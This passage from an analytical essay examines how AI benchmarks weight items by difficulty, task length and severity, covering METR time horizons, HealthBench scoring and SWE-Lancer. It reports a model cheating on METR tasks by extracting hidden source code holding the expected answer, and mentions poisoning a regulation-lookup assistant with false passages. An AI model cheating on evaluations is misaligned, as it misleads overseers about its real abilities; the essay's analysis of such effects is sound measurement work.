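Sun and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps. Their method, BenchFill, has a language model rewrite existing items to reach a difficulty in the middle of a gap. The researchers then estimate each new item's difficulty from the panel's attempts, and human experts check the selected items. On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average was 33%, compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget and 35% for perfectly placed items.

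So the method can produce items of a chosen difficulty. But narrowing the gaps hardly changes what the overall score measures, because the new items get so little weight. MMLU-Pro-Biology had 717 items, so a model that went from failing all three new ones to solving them would gain only 0.4 points. An evaluator would have to look at results by difficulty to notice the improvement. The effect is larger on small benchmarks. For example, the researchers also released a version of AIME24 with 20 extra items, which make up 40% of the score.

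In another experiment, they removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to make its mix more uniform, then compared its ranking of the 12 models with their ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when they removed the same number of items at random. This is some evidence that an uneven mix distorts rankings, but about 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

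### Problems with the difficulty scale

The guarantee against reversal depends heavily on L, which nobody knows for a real pair of models. MATH-500, for example, is 0.164 from uniform, so any lead above 3.3 points is safe from reversal if L is 0.2, but the lead must exceed 16.4 points if L is 1. An evaluator could estimate L by plotting the lead against difficulty, but with enough data to do that reliably, they could calculate the score under the target directly, without the bound.

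The theorems also conflict with the method of estimating difficulty. In the one-parameter model, the more able of two language models is more likely to answer each item correctly, so no choice of difficulty weights could reverse their order, and no improvement could be limited to one part of the scale. The problems the theorems describe can happen only if the equation behind the difficulty estimates is wrong.

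Giving each item a single difficulty figure is a simplification, and it is wrong to some extent. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the weaker of two models did better on an item in 26% of comparisons, compared with 4% on AIME24. Some of these reversals are due to chance, especially on MedQA, where each model had only four attempts per item. But the more often the weaker model does better on an item, the less meaningful a single difficulty figure is.

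The theorem on gaps covers a very unlikely worst case, in which the improvement drops abruptly to zero at the edges of the stretch. Suppose instead that the improvement can change by at most 10 points per tenth of the scale (an L of 1), and that a model improves by 30 points over a tenth of the scale. HumanEval's largest gap is 0.165 wide. If the improved stretch falls inside it, the nearest item is at most 0.033 from the stretch, so the model must improve by at least 27 points on that item.

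Whether a target is uniform depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. For a model with an ability of 0, items of difficulty 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have failure rates of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The difficulties are evenly spaced, but the failure rates bunch together near 100%. A uniform target on the difficulty scale therefore gives the range from 95% to 98% as much weight as the range from 50% to 73%, and it's hard to say why that should be neutral.

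A single item can also stretch the scale. If 99 items are evenly spread between difficulties 0 and 3, adding one at 6 moves all the others into the lower half of the rescaled range. This raises the distance from a uniform distribution from nearly zero to about 0.25.

The argument for caution doesn't settle which scale to use, because it starts from a lead averaged evenly over the chosen scale, which uniform weights naturally preserve. If it started from a lead averaged over failure rates, or over some bank's actual mix of requests, the same proof would support weights that match that average instead.

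Two items of equal difficulty may be hard for unrelated reasons. One coding task might need a little-known software library and another a long chain of reasoning. A model with new training data about the library would solve only the first. Sun and colleagues tried models with two or three kinds of ability on 15 of the smaller benchmarks, but most of the fits were unstable. The panel was probably too small to fit them reliably, so this doesn't show that one kind of ability is enough. Leaving out any one of the 12 models barely changed the estimated difficulties, but a panel of much stronger models might still order the items differently.

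### From difficulty to failure rates in use

Like the weights in the first section, difficulty weights give the failure rate in use only if they match the mix of actual requests. Uniform weights would understate the failure rate for a specialist firm that mostly sends hard requests, so they are not a cautious choice.

A benchmark doesn't show the difficulty mix of actual requests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that designers choose items to span a range of difficulty. They also argue that as models improve, only items near the limit of the best models' ability still distinguish between them. If designers respond by adding harder items, the benchmark's mix changes as models improve, regardless of what users request.

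An operator could find the difficulty mix by running a panel of models on a random sample of real requests and grading the answers. But grading the system's own answers to those requests would give its failure rate directly, with less work. Measuring the mix makes more sense if the operator can reuse it for many later systems. Even then, each system has to fail on the benchmark's hard items as often as on hard requests in use, which is the first section's assumption of likeness within strata.

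### Predicting results on items a model hasn't seen

Item response theory can also predict how a model would do on items it has not been given. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. The researchers repeatedly split the models at random into 55 for fitting the equations and 10 for testing the predictions.

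Their version gives each model a general ability, which counts on every item, and several more specific ones. It also gives each item its own slope, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the basic version with a single ability, an item's information about that ability is

information = slope² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success. With a slope of 1, an item the model has an even chance of solving provides 0.25 units, and one it solves 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. The full method extends this idea to several abilities and chooses each new item to improve the predictions as much as possible, given the model's answers so far.

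After 16 items, the predicted scores on 112 other tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 items by less than 6. For a model with around 70% accuracy, random sampling would need about 27 items per task, or about 3,000 in all, to match the 16-item result. Krumdick and colleagues also made the method choose items with short questions and answers more often, which cut by 85% the amount of text a model had to process to reach an average error of 7 points.

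These savings are impressive for anyone who wants a rough profile of a new model. But an average error of 7 points is far too large to support a claim that a system fails 3% of the time, and the error on individual tasks can be much larger. The other tasks were also new only to the 10 test models. The method got the items' difficulties from the 55 other models, which had already answered every item, so it can't predict results on a task that no model has tried.

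The study is weak evidence about models stronger than the reference panel. Its 20 random splits, with 10 test models in each, gave 200 tests, and on average only three or four of them would involve a model stronger than all 55 reference models. Poor predictions in those cases would hardly affect the overall average. The main analysis also excluded explicit reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the results would carry over.

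Predictions are likely to be less accurate for stronger models. An item that no reference model has solved might have a difficulty of 4 or 8, and the old results can't distinguish between the two. A new model with an ability of 5 would have a 73% chance of solving the item in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. Predictions are therefore least reliable on the hardest items, which are the ones people most want to know about when a stronger model appears.

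### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has a capability, and an S-shaped curve links them to the model's score. The index can therefore compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. With slopes of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has a capability of about 2, and one that scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 3 has a capability of 3. Scores from other models tested on both benchmarks show how far apart the two difficulties are. Benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to 0% or 100% have little influence on the comparison, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. The index is useful for following progress after individual benchmarks have become too easy, but it combines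 all abilities into one number, and its points don't correspond to any number of failures in use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

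## METR's time horizon and its task weights

METR's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four files, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

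METR paid professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where there were none. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response theory equation again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

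In late 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 27 minutes the odds of success are four to one, so

(289/27)^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.585

and for an eight-hour task

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.585) ≈ 43%

These two horizons are out of date. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it, including this one.

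The curve falls gradually, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by only a third. The success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Time horizons are therefore a poor basis for claims about small failure rates.

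The 43% is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. In the tracker's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Weights for families of similar tasks

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. One family, for example, asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one can probably make the others, so the results are correlated. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, both when averaging success rates and when fitting the curve.

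The table compares this with two simpler schemes, for a suite with one family of 1 task and one of 16.

| Scheme | Weight of the single task | Weight of each of the 16 | Larger family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per task | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Inverse square root | 1 | 1/4 | 80% |
| Equal weight per family | 1 | 1/16 | 50% |

A model that solves the single task and none of the others would score 6%, 20% or 50%.

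*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's data, explains what each weighting scheme estimates. Equal weight per task gives the expected result on a task drawn at random from the suite, and equal weight per family gives the expected result on a randomly drawn family. METR's scheme lies between the two and has no such simple interpretation.

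METR's square-root weighting is a sensible compromise for precision. Equal weight per task would give the most precise average if tasks in a family passed and failed independently, and equal weight per family would be best if they always passed or failed together. By the formula for clustered questions, a weight of 1/4 per task is best for a family of 16 when the correlation between two of its tasks is 0.2. But none of the three schemes weights tasks by how often people need them done, and the number of crossword tasks in the suite doesn't measure how often people need a crossword.

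In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that dropping the family weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

### What other modelling choices change

The same note tries many other changes, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min for Opus 4.6 |
| Count tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
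| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min for Opus 4.6 |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min for Opus 4.6 |
| Correct for noise and use only private tasks | 5 h 20 min for Opus 4.6 |

When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep curve and make the fit flatter. Because few long tasks constrain the other end, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the short failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

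The effect of the private tasks, a 40% difference, comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take about eight hours each. Only five are in the current suite, and all five are public. Judging by their names, each seems to be its own family, in which case it counts four times as much as a task from a family of 16. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

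METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. The confidence intervals account for task selection and often extend a factor of two in each direction.

### Few long tasks and a model that cheats

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but none takes longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds on 43% of 31 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points. Running each task more times would hardly reduce that error, because repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, it also warned that measurements above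 16 hours are unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, how METR scores some attempts can decide the result. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

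| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so almost nothing constrained the curve at those lengths.

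A program that only tricks its tests is useless to a customer, so the usual rule of counting cheating as failure comes closest to the success rate in actual use. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. The rule also describes actual use only if the model cheats about as often there as in the evaluation, and METR says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often it cheats.

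METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its competitors relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

### Claims about similar tasks of tested lengths

The evidence for time horizons is strongest on tasks like those in the suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian agree that human time is a good predictor overall, but not everywhere on the scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves allow for this and, on average, predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's approach under all three weighting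 schemes. The gain came mostly from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The post also warns that the task topics are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally.

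These are good reasons to distrust a single model's horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. Kwa and colleagues note that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction, so they have more confidence in the growth rate than in any one horizon. They estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

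Errors in the human times could make the horizons either too long or too short. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than they look, because of the same regression to the mean that affected the ImageNet replication, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. But METR counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks more than half of attempts often failed. If the people who failed would have needed more time, the tasks are longer than they look. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

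The choice of people matters more than either of these errors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample. METR responds to the general point on its tracker, saying that its contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, but lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. On a few real problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in contractor time would be 16 to 58 minutes in maintainer time. The ratio comes from very few problems, but it suggests that a company should not compare a model's horizon with the hours its own experienced staff would need.

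### Claims about longer tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If horizons instead kept growing at the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025, the date would be about 2027. Their intervals leave out possible changes in the trend and differences between the suite and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

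Using the curve to predict one model's success on a month-long task is even less reliable. In its March note, METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which assumes a model can fail at any point during a task, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve. The table compares the two curves' predictions when both pass through the historical values for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task length | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
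|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 41% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 22% |
| 167 hours | 11% | 2% |

The difference between the curves at eight hours is too small to detect with 31 tasks. At a month they differ by a factor of five, but the suite has no tasks that long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a still simpler curve, with a constant half-life. If success halved with every 4 hours 49 minutes of work, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes, and success on a month-long task would be practically impossible.

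Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the present relationship between human time and difficulty to hold for longer tasks. It might flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steeper. The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But human times are harder to obtain for such tasks. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement.

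### Claims about less tidy work

METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than real ones. A program scores them, no other people or AI agents are involved, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment doesn't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves, which is mildly reassuring about the trend. However, even the messier half was scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover work that a person has to judge.

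METR's later evidence on that is less favourable. According to the tracker, performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time a task takes humans may not be the right scale outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and models' success in understanding videos, and that another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the link is weak, a horizon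 is a poor guide to which tasks a model will complete.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict extrapolations from METR's chart. He writes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. METR had already warned against several such readings. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR (2026)), one of the original paper's lead authors wrote that many people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

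Naam's data are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they also have a sampling problem, because employees choose which tasks to give a model and may hand over harder ones as it improves. The success rate on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than the model's ability. Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate.

A firm that knows how much of its work is untidy can't correct METR's figures with frequency weights alone. It also needs a success rate for untidy tasks, which has to come from tests on such tasks.

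## Severity weights in medical, building-code and freelance software tests

METR counts a failed task as a failure, however much damage the failure would do. Other developers weight failures by their consequences, which makes the score look like a measure of harm. But expected harm, like the expected cost in the first section, also depends on how often each kind of input occurs:

expected harm per use = Σ f × p × s

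For each kind of input, f is its share of use, p is the system's failure rate on it, and s is the severity of one failure. A severity-weighted test score usually leaves out f.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a health chatbot.

| | Minor questions | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use (f) | 99% | 1% |
| Severity of one failure (s) | 1 | 100 |
| Old version's failure rate (p) | 10% | 5% |
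| New version's failure rate (p) | 4% | 8% |

The old version's expected harm is 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.149 per use, compared with 0.120 for the new version. If a test has equal numbers of minor questions and emergencies, and its failure score is the severity of the failed items divided by the severity of all the items, the old version scores (0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 100)/101 = 5.0% and the new one scores 8.0%. The test therefore favours the old version, which does more harm. The test's failure rates and severities are correct, but emergencies make up half of its items and only 1% of actual use.

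### HealthBench and its physicians' points

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a language model decides which of them a response meets. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an independent study, describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

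score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

One conversation is with a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three of its criteria. A response gets 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise seeking professional help should symptoms such as numbness develop. On these three criteria alone, the scores would be:

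| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and texting advice, no warning | 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 | 67% |
| Posture advice and the warning | 9 | 60% |
| Posture advice only | 9 − 5 = 4 | 27% |
| None of the three | −5 | −33% |

The response that omits the warning scores higher than the one that includes it, because the texting tip makes up for the omission. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this scoring compensatory and contrasts it with its own benchmark, which sets a minimum level of coverage.

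The points also don't measure harm on a common scale. A 5-point penalty lowers the score by 33 percentage points here, where 15 positive points are available, but would lower it by only 10 in a conversation with 50. The benchmark counts each conversation equally, but according to *Medmarks* (2026) most are synthetic, so their mix is weak evidence of what patients ask. A separate "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations, on which the frontier models of the time scored below 32%, also adds a difficulty weight.

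*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each response's negative score to zero, so further harm doesn't lower the score of a response already at zero. For HealthBench Professional, a later version, *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts each grade for response length and applies the zero limit only to the final average. With one response at 60% and another at −33%, the first method gives an average of 30% and the second gives 13%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for avoiding each penalty, which would raise the posture-only response from 27% to 45% (9/20), though none of these percentages measures the share of harm avoided.

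Graders must also agree on whether a response meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro F1 score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.709.

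Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so replacing a few graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed more often on emergency referrals (25.8%) than on whether a response expressed suitable uncertainty (19.2%), which is a weakness in a test of serious harm. These checks cover only whether a response meets a criterion, not whether the criterion deserves 9 points or 5.

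*MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses positive and negative criteria, found that a GPT-5 grader agreed with physicians more on the negative criteria (0.920) than on the positive ones (0.768), on a scale that corrects for chance. This is mildly encouraging for severity scoring, but if responses seldom trigger a penalty, graders can agree most of the time by marking it absent.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent rationale for valuing one criterion above another. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines the criteria in HealthBench Professional. Its model judge flagged 29.6% of them for bundling several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. The 9-point criterion for neck pain, for example, requires both symptom relief and better posture, so a strict grader would give nothing to a response that covers only posture. Splitting the criterion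 into two equal parts would give that response 4.5 points, raising its score on the three criteria above by 30 percentage points. When the researchers split bundled criteria in two other benchmarks, scores rose by much less in one and fell in the other.

### Safety weights in a building-regulation test

A master's thesis from November, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), uses 150 questions about UK building rules to test an assistant that looks up answers in official documents. In many runs, the document collection also contained false passages meant to change an answer, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

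The test gives a weight of 3 to the 93 questions about life safety, 2 to the 50 about compliance or property, and 1 to the 7 general ones. With e equal to 1 for a wrong or incomplete answer and 0 for a correct one,

severity-weighted error rate = Σ w·e / Σ w

Across 97 runs, this rate averaged 0.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary error rate. The difference was positive in 71 runs, zero in 9 and negative in 17. Because all the runs draw on the same 150 questions, a few difficult life-safety questions could repeatedly produce this apparent tilt towards safety-critical errors. Of the 95 runs with an interval for the difference, the interval included zero in 87 and was entirely above zero in 8.

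The weights could not have changed the result much in any case. The total weight is 93 × 3 + 50 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 386, an average of 2.57 per question. If every error were on a life-safety question, the weighted rate would exceed the ordinary one by a factor of

3 / 2.57 = 1.166

So the weights could raise an error rate by at most about 17%, and in practice they raised it by about 4%.

The limit is low mainly because 62% of the questions are in the top class. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would raise it only to 1.53. Even if the other two classes had zero weight, the limit would be 150/93, or 1.61. A test with 10 life-safety questions and 140 general ones would have a limit of 2.65 with weights of only 3 and 1. The similarity of the weighted and unweighted rates is therefore weak evidence that errors are spread evenly across levels of severity.

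The labels are also unreliable. A blind re-rating matched the original weight on only 91 of the 150 questions. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.226. Random labelling errors would make any real tilt look smaller than it is.

Refusals are another problem, because the calculation includes only questions the assistant answered. If the assistant refused every life-safety question it would otherwise have got wrong, its severity-weighted error rate would fall, but the architect asking about the stair would still have no answer.

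### SWE-Lancer and the price of a job

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, weights each task by the price a client paid for it. It has over 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, worth about $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, according to Noever and McKee's *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). A model "earns" the price of each job it completes. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the managerial ones, and earned about $403,000, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

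A price measures what success is worth to the client, which can differ greatly from the cost of failure. A botched $50 fix costs little if a test catches it, but could cost far more than $32,000 if it exposes customers' card details. The price is an even less direct measure in the managerial jobs, where the model only chooses between proposals written by other people but earns the full payment for a correct choice.

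Counting dollars instead of jobs can greatly change the size of a model's lead. In *SWE-Manager*, Tan, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose proposals and compared it with GPT-5 on the managerial jobs. The small model chose correctly 53.21% of the time, against 44.15% for GPT-5, and earned 57.75% of the money, against 37.75%. On the 265 jobs in the public set, the accuracy figures correspond to 141 and 117 correct choices. The 24 extra jobs would be worth about $24,000 at the average price, but the actual gap was $52,875. More than half of the gap therefore came from differences in the value of the jobs each model got right, rather than in their number.

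A few expensive jobs can also reduce the effective sample size sharply. In a set of 1,400 jobs worth $1 million in total, a single $32,000 job limits the effective sample size to about 590, even if all the other jobs have the same price. The actual prices vary, so the true figure must be lower. The table shows an invented set with the same number of jobs and the same total.

| Price per job | Jobs | Total paid | Share of the sum of squared weights |
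|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1,300 | $390,000 | 1.5% |
| $4,000 | 90 | $360,000 | 18.4% |
| $25,000 | 10 | $250,000 | 80.1% |

The effective sample size for earnings is about 128. For a model with a 40% chance of completing any job, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the share of jobs completed and 4.3 points, or $43,000, for the share of money earned. Ten jobs account for 80% of the variance in earnings. If the model always fails the expensive jobs, they add no variance. Its earnings then look stable, but this is misleading because an improved model that completes just one of those jobs would earn $25,000 more.

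These standard errors apply to claims about similar jobs outside the set. A faulty high-paying job would distort even the total for the set. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a re-implementation from the UK government, excludes three coding jobs because of problems with them, leaving 460 in the public version. It reports both the percentage of jobs completed and the money earned, so readers can see when the two diverge.

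Noever and McKee built a similar benchmark from job advertisements and weighted each task by a price that a statistical model predicted from the task's skill tags. The predictions explained about 65% of the variation in actual prices, so the weights themselves contained errors.

### Ordered labels and ratios

A $3,000 job is worth ten $300 jobs, but most severity scales only rank failures. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the World Health Organization's labels of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. These labels rank death above severe harm, but they don't specify how many cases of severe harm would be as bad as one death.

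Suppose system A has four minor failures and system B has one severe failure.

| Severe-to-minor ratio | A's total | B's total | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 4 to 1 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 10 to 1 | 4 | 10 | A |

All three ratios respect the order of the labels, so the labels can't settle which system is better.

The same choice is implicit in numbered scales. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, has GPT-4o rate the severity of each item from 0 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. In an average of such ratings, a lethal outcome rated 7 counts the same as seven minor ones rated 1, which is hard to defend. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood and severity of harm on separate seven-point scales. Multiplying the two ratings would not give expected harm, because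 an outcome rated 7 for "virtually certain" is far more than seven times as likely as one rated 1 for "negligible".

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show how much the ratios between severity weights can vary on a single rating scale. Their benchmark has 100 cases modelled on doctors' real requests for specialist advice, plus ten reworded variants of each. Three physicians rated every possible action from 1 (should not be done) to 9 (should be done). Doing an action rated 1, or omitting one rated 9, counts as severe harm. Ratings of 2 and 8 mark moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. Weighting errors by the rating's distance from the midpoint of 5 would give weights of 4, 3 and 2, so a severe error would count twice as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues instead counted severe errors 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times as much. Of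 the two systems above, the first ratio would favour B and the second A.

The weights 1, 8 and 24 came from a grid search for a region where small changes in the weights hardly affected the ranking of the models. This keeps the leaderboard stable, but it is not evidence that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. Rankings also become stable at extreme ratios, because severe errors then determine the order.

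A tester can sometimes tell which of two systems did better from the order of severity alone, before choosing any numerical weights. If one system has no more severe failures than another, no more severe and moderate failures combined, and no more failures in total, it does at least as well under any weights that follow that order. For example, a system with 1 severe, 3 moderate and 10 mild failures does better than one with 2 severe, 3 moderate and 9 mild failures whenever a severe failure counts more than a mild one.

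### Who sets the ratio, and how to report it

The ratio is a value judgement, and the right one depends on who bears the consequences. A patient, a hospital and its insurer could reasonably disagree about how many unnecessary blood tests are as bad as one missed heart attack. Wu and colleagues asked their physicians to consider only medical harm to the patient, so a hospital that also considers financial cost would need different weights.

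Having a language model set the severities takes little effort but doesn't make them objective. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to grade medical answers, cites a study that found almost no agreement between models on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though each model was consistent with itself. A different model could therefore produce different severities, and repeating the ratings with the same model would not reveal the disagreement.

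The simplest way to report sensitivity is to give the break-even ratio. In the example, B is better unless a severe failure is more than four times as bad as a minor one. Each reader can then apply their own ratio. The general formula, when A has more minor failures and B has more severe ones, is

break-even ratio = (A's extra minor failures) / (B's extra severe failures)

The break-even ratio has sampling error, which is large when the ratio depends on a single severe failure. If B had happened to have two severe failures, the ratio would have been 2, and with none, B would have been better at any ratio.

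When there are more than two systems or levels of severity, testers can publish the ranking under several sets of weights. *SQBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, does something similar for its three layers of tasks. Its main score weights the layers 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The report also gives the pass rate for each layer, the pass rate with all 220 tasks weighted equally, and results under other weighting schemes.

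### Reporting severe failures separately

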